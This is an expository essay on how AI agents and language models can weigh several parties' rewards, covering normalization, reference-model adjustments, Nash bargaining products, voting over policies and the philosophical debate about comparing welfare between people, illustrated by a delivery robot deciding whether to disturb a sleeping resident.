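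None of these adjustments accounts for how much anyone gains or loses. Normalizing first gives replies A to D in the first table the same advantages whether the harmlessness scores measure rudeness to a stranger or injuries a thousand times worse. It lets helpfulness and harmlessness influence the model equally, but doesn't show that one standard deviation of helpfulness is worth as much to the user as one standard deviation of harmlessness is to the stranger.

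The experiments can't establish this either, because they measure success by correctness, length, format or another model's judgment. An accurate, readable translation is plainly better than an English text with a high readability score, so we can see that equal influence helped there. We have no comparable test for whether a model has given a stranger's injury the right weight. Ichihara and colleagues warn that equal weights can be unsuitable when priorities differ, such as between safety and style.

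### Measuring from a reference model

Some rules maximize the lowest of several rewards instead of their sum, to protect the group that a model serves worst. Like the considerate agent's worst-case rule, they depend on where each reward's zero lies. In the first table, every harmlessness score is below every helpfulness score, so a rule that raises the lower of the two averages would optimize only harmlessness.

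Wang, Gui and colleagues (2025), in *MPO*, deal with this by comparing each reward with the outputs of a reference model, which is the language model before this stage of training. They replace a reply's reward r with

r − β log E[exp(r/β)],

where E is the average over the reference model's replies to the same prompt. The number β controls how strongly training keeps the new model close to the reference model. Adding a constant to every reward also adds it to the subtracted term, so the constant cancels. The adjusted rewards must also overlap, so no reward can be lower than another for every possible reply.

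The adjustment shifts the scores but doesn't divide them by their spread. Suppose β is 1 and the reference model writes only replies A and B from the first table, equally often. The adjusted scores for A and B are 0.57 and −1.43 for helpfulness (average −0.43) and −0.34 and 0.26 for harmlessness (average −0.04), so helpfulness now has the lower average. If we multiply the original harmlessness scores by ten, their adjusted average falls to −2.31, and harmlessness has the lower average instead. The method therefore removes arbitrary zero points, but the rewards still need a common unit.

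Wang and colleagues use the adjustment to combine models that each specialize in one preference. They raise each model's probability for a reply to the power of that model's weight, multiply the results and rescale the products so that the probabilities add up to one. An algorithm chooses the weights to raise the lowest adjusted reward, without further reinforcement learning.

They tested this on a Qwen 2.5 model with 7 billion parameters, using helpfulness, harmlessness and humor as the three objectives. GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 compared the outputs with the reference model's. With β at 0.5, the combined model won 54.9%, 53.1% and 57.1% of the comparisons that weren't ties. Its lowest win rate was therefore 53.1%, compared with 46.1% for an earlier method that trains directly on the lowest reward and 50.0% for a simple mixture of the specialized models. With β at 0.1, all three methods did worse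 than the reference model on helpfulness, and the new method's lowest win rate was 46.3%.

In the test with the lower β, the algorithm gave the humorous model a weight of almost zero because the harmless model already scored well on humour. A weight near zero under this rule therefore doesn't mean that humour is unimportant.

For bystanders, the choice of reference model changes what "worst off" means. The adjusted rewards measure each group's welfare relative to what the reference model already provides. If that model serves one group well and another badly, the adjustment removes much of the difference between them, and the rule protects the group that gains least from training, which may not be the group with the lowest welfare.

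### Payments between agents

Rewards can also change while agents are learning, for instance when a sensor wears out or prices rise. Altmann, Phan and colleagues (2026), in *Dynamic Incentivized Cooperation under Changing Rewards*, studied how such changes affect agents that reward or penalize one another to encourage cooperation. One of their tests was a repeated prisoner's dilemma, in which each agent loses 1 point if both cooperate and 2 if both defect. If only one defects, it loses nothing and the other loses 3. Defecting is better for each agent whatever the other does, but both do better if both cooperate than if both defect.

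Applying the same positive affine transformation to all the rewards in a training period doesn't affect ordinary learning if returns are normalized over that period. But agents that learn this way often end up defecting, because normalization doesn't make them consider each other.

A fixed incentive can solve that problem until the payoffs change. In a scheme called MATE, agents reward cooperation with tokens of a fixed value. For the payoffs above, a token must be worth at least 1 point to make cooperation the better choice. If all the payoffs grow tenfold, it must be worth at least 10.

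Altmann and colleagues' method, DRIVE, replaces the fixed token with a difference between rewards. An agent whose result is at least as good as it expected sends its reward to its neighbours. Each neighbour subtracts that number from its own recent average and sends back the difference, which changes both agents' rewards. If one agent defects and gets 0 while the other gets −3, the difference is −3. The two agents' rewards are then swapped, leaving the defector with −3 and the other with 0, and cooperating is now better for each agent whatever the other does. Multiplying all the payoffs by ten also multiplies the difference by ten, so cooperating remains the better choice.

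The researchers compared the schemes in the prisoner's dilemma, in coin-collecting games with two and four agents, and in a game in which twelve agents can harvest apples faster than they grow back. They ran each method 20 times over 4,000 training periods. Depending on the schedule, the rewards rose steadily, decayed towards zero, started ten times higher and then rose in steps, or oscillated. Agents using DRIVE kept cooperating under the first three schedules. Under the oscillating schedule, their cooperation dropped briefly whenever the rewards came close to zero, then recovered.

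MATE did about as well as DRIVE when rewards stayed fixed, but changing them made it perform worse in every case except the harvest game with steadily rising rewards. It sometimes did worse than ordinary learning. LIO, in which agents learn how much reward to give each other, maintained its performance under the changes in the four-agent coin game but got worse elsewhere. A scheme that penalizes unequal rewards never did better than ordinary learning in the coin games with changing rewards, and it had failed to produce cooperation in the prisoner's dilemma even with the original payoffs.

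DRIVE is invariant to rescaling only if everyone's rewards change by the same factor. If a programmer multiplied only the second agent's payoffs by ten, two cooperating agents would receive −1 and −10, and the method would treat the 9-point difference as a sign of exploitation. DRIVE also relies on agents to report their rewards truthfully. A delivery robot that exchanged reward differences with a resident would adapt if a software update rescaled both their rewards by the same factor, but someone would first have to establish that a point meant the same to each of them.

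## Decision rules that need no common scale

Adding or subtracting two parties' numbers requires a common unit. A decision rule can avoid this by multiplying the parties' gains, or by using only the order in which each party ranks the outcomes. Under either rule, multiplying only the resident's figures by ten doesn't change the robot's choice. But multiplying gains requires a baseline to measure them from, and rankings leave out how strongly each party prefers one outcome to another.

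### Multiplying gains

The product rule comes from bargaining theory. Nash (1950), in *The Bargaining Problem*, considers two people who could both benefit from an agreement. Each person's gain is their utility under the agreement minus their utility without one. The solution is the agreement with the largest product of gains among those that benefit both people.

In Nash's example, Bill and Jack can swap goods but have no money. The swap with the largest product of gains gives Jack a book, a whip, a ball and a bat, and gives Bill a pen, a toy and a knife. Bill gives up goods worth 8 points to him and receives goods worth 20, so he gains 12. Jack gives up 4 points and receives 9, so he gains 5, and the product is 60. A rule that maximizes the sum of the gains could have Bill give only the book for the same three goods. The total gain would rise from 17 to 18, but Jack would gain nothing.

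If we multiply all of Jack's figures by ten, the product for every swap rises tenfold, so the same swap wins, with a product of 600. Maximising the sum, however, would now mean giving Jack all of Bill's goods, with at most the pen in return.

The algebra is short. If a party's utility is u under some option and d at the baseline, replacing u with au + b changes the gain to

(au + b) − (ad + b) = a(u − d).

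The constant b cancels, and the factor a multiplies the product for every option equally.

Nash derived the rule from three conditions. No available agreement may be better for both people than the solution. Removing other agreements must not change the solution. And if the set of possible gains is symmetrical between the two people, they must gain equally. The proof relies on the freedom to rescale each person's gains, which lets Nash choose units in which the agreement with the largest product gives each person a gain of 1. No available agreement can then have gains that add up to more than 2, because mixing it by lottery with the agreement at (1, 1) could give a product above 1. The set therefore fits inside a symmetrical square with (1, 1) on its edge. The point (1, 1) is the only one in the square that meets the first and third conditions, so by the second condition it is also the solution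 for the original set.

In 1979, the economists Mamoru Kaneko and Kenjiro Nakamura extended the product from bargaining to choices made for a whole society. They measured each person's gain from a state they assumed to be among the worst imaginable for everyone. *Socially Fair Reinforcement Learning* (Mandal and Gan, 2022) adapted Kaneko and Nakamura's axioms to agents that serve several people. The central axiom is that a comparison between two policies may depend only on the ratio of each person's values under them, which doesn't change if someone's rewards are doubled. If the ranking must also respect unanimous improvements, treat everyone alike and be continuous, and every state offers at least four actions, the product is the only measure that qualifies.

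### A caring weight as an exponent

To give the resident a weight w, we raise the resident's gain to the power w:

(task gain) × (resident's gain)^w.

Multiplying the resident's figures by a now multiplies every option's score by a^w, so the choice still doesn't change. Kalai (1977), in *Nonsymmetric Nash solutions and replications of 2-person bargaining*, showed that dropping Nash's symmetry condition leads to weighted products like this one, and that duplicating the bargainers gives the same solutions. A weight of 2 therefore treats the resident as two people with identical preferences.

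The weight can also be read in percentages. With a weight of 0.5, the robot will give up about half a percent of the task's gain to raise the resident's gain by one percent. In points, it will give up about w × (task's gain ÷ resident's gain) for each extra point the resident gains. In the formula w = c × k, the exponent corresponds to c, the degree of care, and the ratio of the two gains corresponds to k, the conversion factor. Unlike the conversion factor in a sum, this ratio changes from option to option, and each of the resident's points counts for more when the resident has gained little.

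The product still involves some comparison between the parties. Taking logarithms turns it into a sum, so *Interpersonally Comparable Utility* describes it as adding utilities in one particular common unit. For example, replacing a plan with a coin toss between that plan and the baseline halves everyone's expected gain. Each logarithm falls by the same amount, about 0.69, so the coin toss counts as an equal loss for everyone.

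### The baseline decides

In the delivery example, the three options are worth −10, −14 and −64 to the task and −20, 0 and 5 to the resident. The table gives the product of gains for two possible baselines. In the second, no robot comes, which we can value at −100 for the task and 0 for the resident.

| Baseline | Pass under the window | Go around the block | Go around, carry up the parcel |
|---|---|---|---|
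| Each party's worst outcome | 54 × 0 = 0 | 50 × 20 = 1,000 | 0 × 25 = 0 |
| No robot comes | 90 × (−20) = −1,800 | 86 × 0 = 0 | 36 × 5 = 180 |

With the first baseline, the robot goes around the block, and with the second, it takes fifty extra steps to carry up the parcel for a benefit of 5 points. Under the second baseline, going around the block would leave the resident only as well off as if the robot had never come. The resident's gain would then be zero, which makes the product zero however well the task goes.

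The weight has no effect in either row. Only one option gives both parties a positive gain, so that option wins at any positive exponent. For the weight to matter, the baseline has to be worse than the available outcomes. Suppose we keep −100 for the task and try two lower baselines for the resident:

| Resident's baseline | Robot takes the detour at weights above | Robot carries up the parcel at weights above |
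|---|---|---|
| −25 | 0.028 | 4.8 |
| −120 | 0.25 | 21 |

Lowering the resident's baseline makes all the resident's gains larger and proportionally closer together, so the difference between a broken night and a quiet one matters less. A manufacturer who wanted a less considerate robot could therefore lower the baseline without changing the weight.

*Intuitions of Compromise* (2024) lists three common baselines: a utility of zero, an extreme value and the result of some default strategy. It treats having to specify one as a minor assumption, but in the delivery example the baseline determines what the robot does. *Multi-Dimensional Matching* (2026) measures gains from each party's average over the possible outcomes. Rescaling a party's figures rescales its average in the same way, so the same option is chosen. For the robot, the averages are about −29.3 and −5, and only the detour is better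 than average for both parties.

A baseline calculated from the available options still depends on which options are listed. If we again list the option of breaking down the resident's door, at a loss of 2,000 points, and measure from the worst outcome, the products are 54 × 1,980 = 106,920 for the direct route and 50 × 2,000 = 100,000 for the detour. The robot then takes the direct route under the window, even though it would never break down the door. With a baseline fixed in advance, removing an unchosen option has no effect, as Nash's second condition requires.

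The baseline was less arbitrary for Nash's bargainers. Nash assumed that neither person could affect the other's well-being without the other's consent, so failing to agree had a definite result. A robot, however, can wake a resident who has agreed to nothing. Nash also considered only situations in which both people could gain, whereas a bystander can often only lose. Suppose the resident is not receiving a parcel, and even the detour makes a faint sound that lowers their welfare by 0.01 points. If the baseline is a street without robots, every delivery leaves the resident worse off, so the robot stays at home. The bystander can veto anything that makes them even slightly worse off.

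The product can also favour lotteries. If the baseline is having no robot, the robot could carry up the parcel on 86% of nights and only take the detour on the others. The expected gains would be 43 and 4.3, giving a product of 184.9, higher than the 180 for always carrying up the parcel. *Rational Bargaining* (2026) objects that a rational decision maker would randomize only between outcomes it considers equally good, whereas the Nash solution can select a coin toss between two outcomes that it would not select separately. The objection is weaker if the lottery is a way of taking turns over many nights, but it still applies to a decision the robot makes once.

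### Products of raw rewards

Several groups have trained or analysed agents that maximize a product of values without subtracting a baseline. Mandal and Gan multiply raw value functions and assume that every reward lies between 0 and 1. *Achieving Fairness in Multi-Agent Markov Decision Processes Using Reinforcement Learning* (2023) adds the logarithms of raw values, which favours the same policies as multiplying the values. *Welfare and Fairness in Multi-objective Reinforcement Learning* (2022), by Fan, Peng and colleagues, points out that this kind of product doesn't depend on the scale of each reward, so designers don't need to tune the scales.

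That is true of multiplication but not of adding a constant. In *Policy Aggregation*, Alamdari and colleagues therefore class these methods as sensitive to affine transformations. If a programmer makes the delivery figures positive by adding 100 to each, the products are 90 × 80 = 7,200 for the direct route, 86 × 100 = 8,600 for the detour and 36 × 105 = 3,780 with the parcel, so the robot takes the detour. If the programmer first divides the resident's figures by ten and then adds 100, the products become 8,820, 8,600 and 3,618, and the robot takes the direct route under the window.

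The larger the added constant C, the more the product behaves like a sum. Multiplying (C + x) by (C + y) gives C² + C(x + y) + xy, and when C is large, the term with x + y determines which option scores highest, so the result again depends on the units. Subtracting each party's value under a fixed baseline policy prevents this, because any added constant cancels. The criticism in *Policy Aggregation* is correct for products of raw values but doesn't apply to Nash's product of gains.

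The constant is a practical problem when a system learns from people's choices. In *Provable Pluralistic Alignment*, Zhong, Gao and colleagues (2024) estimate a separate reward function for each party from comparisons between pairs of replies. These comparisons depend only on differences in reward, so they can't show whether a constant has been added to every reply's reward. Zhong and colleagues add one large enough to make all the values positive. Their guarantees hold only for that constant, and they note that a different one may lead to a different policy.

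A designer also has to decide whether to multiply users' average gains or to average the product of their gains over episodes. Fan and colleagues give the example of a policy that tosses a coin in each episode to decide which of two users gets 1 point and which gets nothing. Each user averages half a point, so the product of averages ranks this policy above one that always gives both users slightly less than half a point, even though the coin toss leaves one user with nothing in every episode. Fan and colleagues instead maximize the average over episodes of the geometric mean, which is the n-th root of the product of n users' gains. The agent then has to keep track of what each user has already received. Finding the best policy by this standard, or one arbitrarily close to it, is computationally intractable even in small, fully known environments, whereas algorithms can maximize the product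 of averages efficiently.

### The space of all policies

*Policy Aggregation* uses only each party's ranking of the possible policies, not their gains. In principle, one could list every policy and hold an ordinary vote, but the number of policies grows exponentially with the number of states. Alamdari and colleagues therefore treat policies as points in a geometric space.

Each policy spends some share of its time in each state taking each action. If the agent discounts the future, early steps count for more. Multiplying these shares by a party's rewards and adding up the results gives the party's average reward. The lists of shares that policies can produce form the occupancy polytope, a flat-sided body in many dimensions. A party's rank for a policy is the fraction of the polytope's volume that contains policies the party likes less, which equals the chance that the party prefers the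 policy to one drawn at random from the polytope. Positive affine transformations of a party's rewards don't change its ranks because they preserve the order of the policies.

For a single choice among the three delivery options, the polytope is a triangle. Its corners are the three options, and its other points are policies that choose between them at random. The detour ranks above 80% of the triangle on the resident's welfare and above about 92.6% on task reward. These percentages equal the detour's scores under range normalization. The ranks reflect more than the order of the three options because the triangle includes the random policies.

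In larger problems, the two measures differ. As a party's return increases, the volume of policies that give that return rises to a single peak and then falls. An improvement near the peak can lift a policy above a large part of the polytope, while an equal improvement near the party's best return lifts it above very little more.

### Voting on policies

Alamdari and colleagues adapt four rules from the theory of voting:

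- **Borda count** adds up the parties' ranks and picks the policy with the highest total.
- **Approval voting** has each party approve every policy that it ranks above a threshold, such as 0.9, and picks a policy with the most approvals. If the threshold is 1, each party approves only its favourites, and the rule becomes plurality voting.
- **The proportional veto core** gives a group of parties the power to veto a share of the policies equal to its share of the parties. Three parties out of five can block a policy if they all prefer the same set of alternatives to it, and that set fills more than 40% of the polytope.
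- **Quantile fairness** makes the lowest rank that any party gives the policy as high as possible.

In the delivery example, a caring weight can multiply the resident's rank in the Borda count. The robot then takes the detour at weights above about 0.093 and carries the parcel up at weights above about 4.6, the same thresholds as under range normalization. But copies of an option matter more than they do under range normalization. If we list ten slightly different versions of the direct route, the triangle becomes an eleven-dimensional body, and the detour beats the direct route only at weights above about 0.54.

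Under the veto core, the weight becomes a share of the veto power. A resident with half the power can exclude any policy they rank below 0.5, including the direct route. With 1% of the power, the resident can still veto a policy of taking the direct route every night, but not one of taking it on 89 nights out of 100.

Quantile fairness has no obvious place for a weight. Counting the resident twice doesn't change the lowest rank, so it doesn't change the policy. With one resident and one task, the robot carries up the parcel on about 6% of nights and just takes the detour on the rest, which gives the resident and the task each a rank of about 0.82. To favour one side, a designer would have to require a higher rank for it.

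Developers of language models already use something close to the Borda count. *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives* (2026) shows that, under ideal conditions, fitting a single reward model to everyone's pooled comparisons ranks replies by their average chance of being preferred to another reply. Zhong and colleagues illustrate a drawback with a population in which half the people value replies A, B and C at 1, 1/2 and 0, and the other half at 0, 1/2 and 1. The three replies tie in the pooled comparisons, although B is a compromise. If a system instead learns the two reward functions separately and multiplies them, B scores 1/4 and A and C score 0.

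### How hard the rules are to compute

Quantile fairness guarantees that, whatever the parties want, there is a policy that every party prefers to at least 1/e, or about 37%, of the polytope. By Branko Grünbaum's inequality, any flat cut through the centre of gravity of such a body leaves at least 1/e of the volume on each side. The policies that a party likes less than the one at the centre of gravity all lie on one side of such a cut, so the central policy has a rank of at least 1/e for everyone. No higher guarantee is possible in general, but a particular problem may allow much more, as the 0.82 in the delivery example shows. The program therefore searches for the highest rank it can give everyone. Once it has estimated the ranks, a standard optimization method can check each candidate quickly.

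In an efficient procedure for the veto core, the parties take turns removing the policies they like least, each cutting about 1/n of the original volume, where n is the number of parties. The program then chooses the remaining policy with the highest total return. Because this last step adds the parties' returns, the procedure is invariant to rescaling only if the returns are first put on a scale from 0 to 1.

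Plurality is much harder. Alamdari and colleagues prove that the problem is NP-hard, and that finding even a rough approximation is too, so no known algorithm can do either in a reasonable time for every large case. Approval voting is NP-hard for thresholds above 7/8 but easy for thresholds up to 1/e, where some policy satisfies everyone. They don't determine how hard the Borda count is, but they prove that a policy with a rank of at least q for everyone achieves at least a fraction q of the highest possible Borda total. General-purpose optimization software solved each of their test problems in less than ten minutes. Alamdari and colleagues expect to need better algorithms for problems with more than thousands of parties, states and actions.

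### The warehouse experiment

In the test, an agent watches over five warehouses, each in a normal, risky or incident stage. At each step, it can do nothing or inspect one warehouse, which returns that warehouse to normal. Every party is penalized 1 point per inspection and more for an incident in a warehouse it cares about. The researchers multiplied each party's penalties by a random factor between 0.25 and the number of parties, so with five parties the largest factor could be twenty times the smallest.

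The voting rules were compared with a utilitarian rule, which adds up the returns, and an egalitarian rule, which raises the lowest return. Each party's return was range-normalized before two measures were calculated. The Gini index measures inequality and is 0 when everybody does equally well. Nash welfare is the geometric mean of the returns. The figures are averages over ten random versions of the problem.

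| Rule | Gini, five parties | Nash welfare, five parties | Gini, ten parties | Nash welfare, ten parties |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Utilitarian | 0.44 | 0.05 | 0.20 | 0.57 |
| Egalitarian | 0.29 | 0.22 | 0.21 | 0.47 |
| Approval, threshold 0.8 | 0.12 | 0.52 | 0.14 | 0.67 |
| Approval, threshold 0.9 | 0.08 | 0.53 | 0.13 | 0.67 |
| Borda count | 0.02 | 0.54 | 0.10 | 0.68 |
| Quantile fairness | 0.02 | 0.54 | 0.06 | 0.65 |

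With five parties, each cared about a different warehouse, and the utilitarian rule achieved the highest total by almost ignoring one party. With ten parties, each cared about a random subset of the warehouses, so their interests overlapped and adding the returns harmed individual parties less. The egalitarian rule also depends on the penalty factors, since multiplying a party's losses by five will usually make it look worst off. Plurality did worst, serving one party perfectly and neglecting nearly all the others.

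These results show that rules based on ranks can protect parties whose returns happen to be small numbers. They don't show that such rules beat other invariant methods, because the researchers didn't test a sum of range-normalized returns or a product of gains measured from each party's worst policy. A program that maximized that product would by definition have the highest Nash welfare, which is the quantity in the table.

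The two measures also leave out the penalty factors when comparing the rules, which is right if the factors are arbitrary. But if one party's incidents really are five times as serious, perhaps because its warehouse stores food for a hospital, an agent should inspect that warehouse more often, and it would score worse in the table for doing so.

### Stakes that ranks leave out

Suppose again that passing under the window breaks the resident's leg, a loss of 5,000 points instead of 20. The resident's rank for the detour rises from 0.8 to 0.999. The harm is 250 times as large, but under the Borda count the weight at which the robot takes the detour falls only from 0.093 to 0.074. Without the parcel, the two routes tie at equal weights however badly the resident is hurt, as they do under range normalization. The choice under the Nash product also stays the same whenever all of a party's gains,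 measured from the baseline, grow by the same factor. The Nash voting that Ecoffet and Lehman tested doesn't multiply gains, despite its name, but its outcome can also be insensitive to the stakes.

Alamdari and colleagues reply that there is no defensible measure of the stakes, because rewards inferred from behaviour have no fixed unit. If the resident's 5,000 points could just as well be 5, a rule loses nothing by ignoring the difference.

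Measuring the loss runs into the same difficulty. Voting researchers use a measure called distortion, which *Distortion of AI Alignment* (2025) traces to work by Ariel Procaccia and Jeffrey Rosenschein in 2006. Distortion is the worst-case ratio of the highest possible total welfare to the total welfare of the option that a voting rule picks. If one person slightly prefers x and another strongly prefers y, a rule based only on their rankings can't take the strength of those preferences into account, and without further assumptions the distortion has no upper limit.

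*Utilitarian Distortion Under Probabilistic Voting* (2026) notes that most early research assumed each voter's utilities add up to one. Under that assumption, the worst case in this example is that the first person values both options at 0.5, while the second values x at 0 and y at 1. Picking x then gives a total of 0.5 instead of 1.5, so the distortion is 3. This limit depends on the assumption, which is itself a normalization. *Optimized Distortion and Proportional Fairness in Voting* (2022) notes that distortion measured by Nash welfare is the same under every such normalization, because multiplying one voter's utilities by a positive constant doesn't affect the comparison. Using Nash welfare avoids the arbitrary choice, but it can't account for differences in stakes between voters either.

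The reply is convincing when the only evidence is a set of preferences with no common unit, but less convincing for a broken leg. Most people would say that a broken leg matters more than four extra steps, even without a complete scale of welfare. A designer could act on this by forbidding the robot to injure anyone and using ranks for everything else. But the designer would then be comparing the resident's loss with the loss in task reward, using knowledge about injuries that neither party's ranking of policies contains.

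## Whether two parties can share a unit of welfare

Since the 1930s, economists have argued about whether a judgment such as "a broken leg matters more than four extra steps" can be true or false, or only expresses a moral choice. If it can be true, the conversion factor k in w = c × k has a correct value that a designer can try to estimate. Otherwise, a designer who picks k is deciding how much each party's interests should count.

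### The case against comparison

In *An Essay on the Nature and Significance of Economic Science*, Robbins (1932) criticized a popular argument for redistribution. According to this argument, people value an extra pound less the more pounds they have, so a rich person values it less than a poor person does, and moving money from rich to poor increases total satisfaction. Robbins objected to using how one person's valuation changes with wealth to infer how two people's valuations compare.

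If we disagree about whether someone prefers one thing to another, we can ask them or watch them choose. We can't settle whether A gets more satisfaction from £1,000 than B gets from £2,000 in this way, because A and B may each claim to get more, and neither can observe what the other feels. A blood test wouldn't measure their satisfaction either. Robbins imagined someone who insists that members of their own caste get ten times as much satisfaction from an income as members of an "inferior" one. We couldn't prove this person wrong, even if we found the view hateful.

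Robbins still allowed a society to treat its members as equally capable of satisfaction, for convenience or out of duty, as long as it didn't present this as a scientific finding. In *Interpersonal Comparisons of Utility* (Robbins, 1997), a reprint of a 1938 comment, he called the practical implications of the disagreement "very slender". A delivery company could therefore adopt an exchange rate between its agent's steps and bystanders' broken nights of sleep, but it would have to defend that rate as a policy.

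Arrow's *A Difficulty in the Concept of Social Welfare* (1950) assumes that utility is not measurable in any sense relevant to welfare economics, so a person's ranking of the possible outcomes describes their tastes completely. This rules out comparing the strength of preferences, whether within one person or between people. In Arrow's example with three voters, a majority prefers disarmament to cold war, cold war to hot war, and hot war to disarmament. Knowing that one voter had far more at stake than the others could settle the choice, but the assumption excludes that information. Blackorby and Bossert argue that using richer information about well-being is the most promising way to escape Arrow's impossibility theorem.

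In 1957, Duncan Luce and Howard Raiffa observed that we seem to have no "outside thing" that two people could both measure to find the relation between their units of utility. With two unmarked thermometers, we can find the relation by putting both in melting ice and then in boiling water.

### Exchanging places

Harsanyi (2008), in *Interpersonal Utility Comparisons*, begins with someone who can't use a concert ticket and wonders which friend would enjoy it most. People make such comparisons all the time, and Harsanyi thought philosophers had greatly exaggerated the difficulty. He proposed that differences in taste have causes, such as genes, education and experience. If R lists all the characteristics that determine someone's tastes, and A describes the person's situation, a single function V(A, R) gives anyone's utility in any situation. Comparing a light sleeper with a heavy one then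 means estimating the same function for two values of R.

Harsanyi admitted that we know very little about V and will make mistakes, especially about people from very different backgrounds, but he argued that a mistaken judgment can still be meaningful. He also thought some comparisons might be impossible. For example, if people claim to get great enjoyment from an obscure kind of abstract art that we don't enjoy at all, we may be unable to tell whether they are deceiving themselves.

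However, V doesn't provide a shared unit if we use it only to predict what people choose. If we multiply its values by ten for all light sleepers, it still predicts the same choices for each of them. To set the scale, we need either preferences about being one person rather than another or a way to measure satisfaction itself.

Harsanyi's 1953 argument relies on preferences of the second kind. An observer imagines having an equal chance of being anyone in society, with that person's tastes as well as their circumstances. If the observer obeys the expected-utility axioms, they will choose the option with the highest average utility. *Harsanyi's simple “proof” of utilitarianism* points out that Harsanyi didn't think he needed a separate assumption that everyone counts equally, because the equal chances already ensure it.

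In the example with two residents, the first loses 20 points on the direct route and the second loses 6 on the detour. An observer with an equal chance of being either resident prefers the detour, but multiplying the second resident's figures by ten reverses that preference. Not knowing which resident they will be prevents the observer from favouring either one, but they still need to know how being woken as the first compares with being woken as the second.

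### What the theorem leaves out

Harsanyi's second argument, from 1955, is a theorem that yields a weighted sum of individual utilities without asking anyone to imagine being someone else. But we need a comparison from outside the theorem to tell whether a large weight favours a person or only corrects for their utility being measured in small units. Greaves, in *A reconsideration of the Harsanyi-Sen-Weymark debate on utilitarianism*, accepts this criticism and concludes that Harsanyi established at most weighted utilitarianism.

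Amartya Sen and John Weymark raised a different objection, which applies even to one person. The utilities in the theorem come from choices between gambles, and Harsanyi hadn't shown that they measure well-being. Judging by our resident's choices between gambles, a quiet night is 80% of the way from the broken night to the parcel. But if the resident dislikes risk and values gambles by the average square root of well-being, a quiet night could be only 64% of the way in terms of well-being, since √0.64 = 0.8.

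If we keep the full range at 25 points, the quiet night is then 16 points better than the broken one instead of 20, and the parcel adds 9 points instead of 5. The robot takes the detour at weights above 0.25 instead of 0.2, and carries up the parcel at weights above about 5.6 instead of 10. If everyone's utility is the square root of their well-being, adding up utilities gives more importance to gains for people who are badly off, unlike the utilitarian rule of adding up well-being itself.

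Harsanyi replied that if we use these utilities to evaluate every policy, refusing to call them welfare only hides that we are utilitarians. Greaves suggests that the two sides may have had different views about what gives a concept meaning. Harsanyi may have wanted a way to measure well-being, which choices between gambles provide, while Sen was willing to rely on introspection.

Greaves rejects both views in their extreme forms but defends Harsanyi's conclusion. She tentatively argues that before decision theory, the word "well-being" didn't refer definitely to any one scale. Harsanyi was therefore entitled to make it precise by using gambles, and the dispute is mainly about words. She seems right about the history of the word, but a designer still has to decide between 0.2 and 0.25. Greaves also sets aside the comparison between people, so k remains unknown even if her defence succeeds.

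### When a rough comparison is enough

In *Collective Choice and Social Welfare* (1970), Sen proposed a middle position. We can be confident that the burning of Rome harmed the other Romans more than it pleased Nero, even without an exact exchange rate between his welfare and theirs. Sen therefore allowed a range of rates and ranked one option above another only if its total welfare was higher at every rate in the range.

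If the range includes every positive exchange rate between the parties' units of welfare, one option ranks above another only when it is better for someone and worse for no one. Narrowing the range makes more pairs of options comparable, and a single rate makes every pair comparable.

Suppose the delivery robot is impartial, so c is 1 and the weight equals k. It should take the detour whenever k is between 0.2 and 10. The table shows what follows if the designer knows only a range for k.

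| Range for k | Ruled out | Still possible |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 to 5 | Window, parcel | Detour |
| 0.1 to 5 | Parcel | Window, detour |
| 0.5 to 50 | Window | Detour, parcel |
| 0.1 to 50 | Nothing | All three |

A designer whose best guess for k is 1.4 can be wrong by a factor of almost seven in either direction, and the robot will still make the right choice. If passing under the window would break the resident's leg, a loss of 5,000 points, the robot should avoid it whenever k is above 0.0008. We therefore need to know k much less precisely to protect people from serious injury than to spare them minor annoyances.

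With several bystanders, it matters whether the uncertainty about their scales is shared. In the example with two residents, let k₁ and k₂ be their conversion factors. The detour is better when

20k₁ − 6k₂ > 4.

Suppose both factors lie between 0.5 and 2. If they must be equal, perhaps because the same method produced both residents' figures, the left side is at least 7, so the detour is always better. But if they can differ, the left side can be as low as 10 − 12 = −2, and the range no longer determines whether the detour is better. A designer may therefore make more progress by making the residents' figures comparable with each other before relating them to the task.

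A robot has to act even when the range leaves several options open. It could use a probability-weighted average of the possible rates, but that average depends on the unit. Suppose k is equally likely to be 0.1 or 10 task points per resident point. The average is 5.05, so the robot takes the detour.

If we measure in resident points instead, one task point is equally likely to be worth 10 resident points or 0.1, which again averages 5.05. This corresponds to a k of 1/5.05, or about 0.198, so the robot passes under the window. The beliefs are the same in both calculations, so averaging gives a definite answer only if we first decide which party's unit to hold fixed.

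### A unit defined by a transfer

In *Interpersonally Comparable Utility*, Peter Caradonna and Zachary Raines define an "outside thing" that could serve as a unit. They begin with a simple case in which a good such as money always raises everyone's utility by the same amount. We could then measure anyone's gain by the amount of money that would raise their utility as much.

Caradonna and Raines generalize this from money to any kind of transfer, which they call a "virtual commodity". Let φ_t(x) be the state of the world we get by adding an amount t to the state x. Adding zero leaves the state unchanged, and adding two amounts one after the other has the same effect as adding their sum. The transfer is a unit for a person's utility function u if

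u(φ_t(x)) = u(x) + t

for every state x and every feasible amount t. Several people's utilities are interpersonally comparable, by this definition, if the same transfer is a unit for all of them.

For one person, a transfer is suitable if it is always welcome and adding the same amount of it to two states never reverses the person's preference between them. Such a transfer always exists. Choosing one determines the person's utility function up to an additive constant, so the function can no longer be rescaled, although someone still has to choose the transfer.

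A group has no common unit if there is some state from which no change would benefit everyone, because no transfer can then be welcome to all of them in every state. Caradonna and Raines prove that, under a mild regularity condition, a common unit exists exactly when, from every state, some small change would raise everyone's utility at the same rate. Two utility functions can therefore lack a common unit even if they represent the same preferences, since one may be a nonlinear transformation of the other.

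If a common unit exists, a proof shows that a planner who compares people only in that unit, treats everyone alike and otherwise satisfies Arrow's conditions must add up the utilities. The proof is presented as an answer to Arrow, who once said that he would like to be a utilitarian but asked, "What are those objects we are adding up?"

### Three rules from three units

The choice of unit also explains how some of the rules for combining preferences are related. Suppose Ann and Bob have lottery tickets that pay nothing, £50 or £100. For Ann, winning £50 is 80% of the way from nothing to £100, and for Bob it is 50% of the way. Consider three transfers:

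- **From nothing to £50.** Moving one percentage point of probability this way raises Ann's expected utility by 0.008 and Bob's by 0.005, if both scales run from 0 to 1. Treating these gains as equal means giving Bob's utility 1.6 times the weight of Ann's. This is a weighted sum of the kind Harsanyi derived.
- **From nothing to £100.** The same movement of probability now raises both expected utilities by 0.01, so Ann and Bob get equal weights. This is relative utilitarianism.
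- **The same percentage increase in the chance of each prize.** If the chances of winning £50 and £100 both rise by 10%, the logarithms of Ann's and Bob's expected gains over winning nothing rise by equal amounts. Adding those logarithms is equivalent to using the Nash product.

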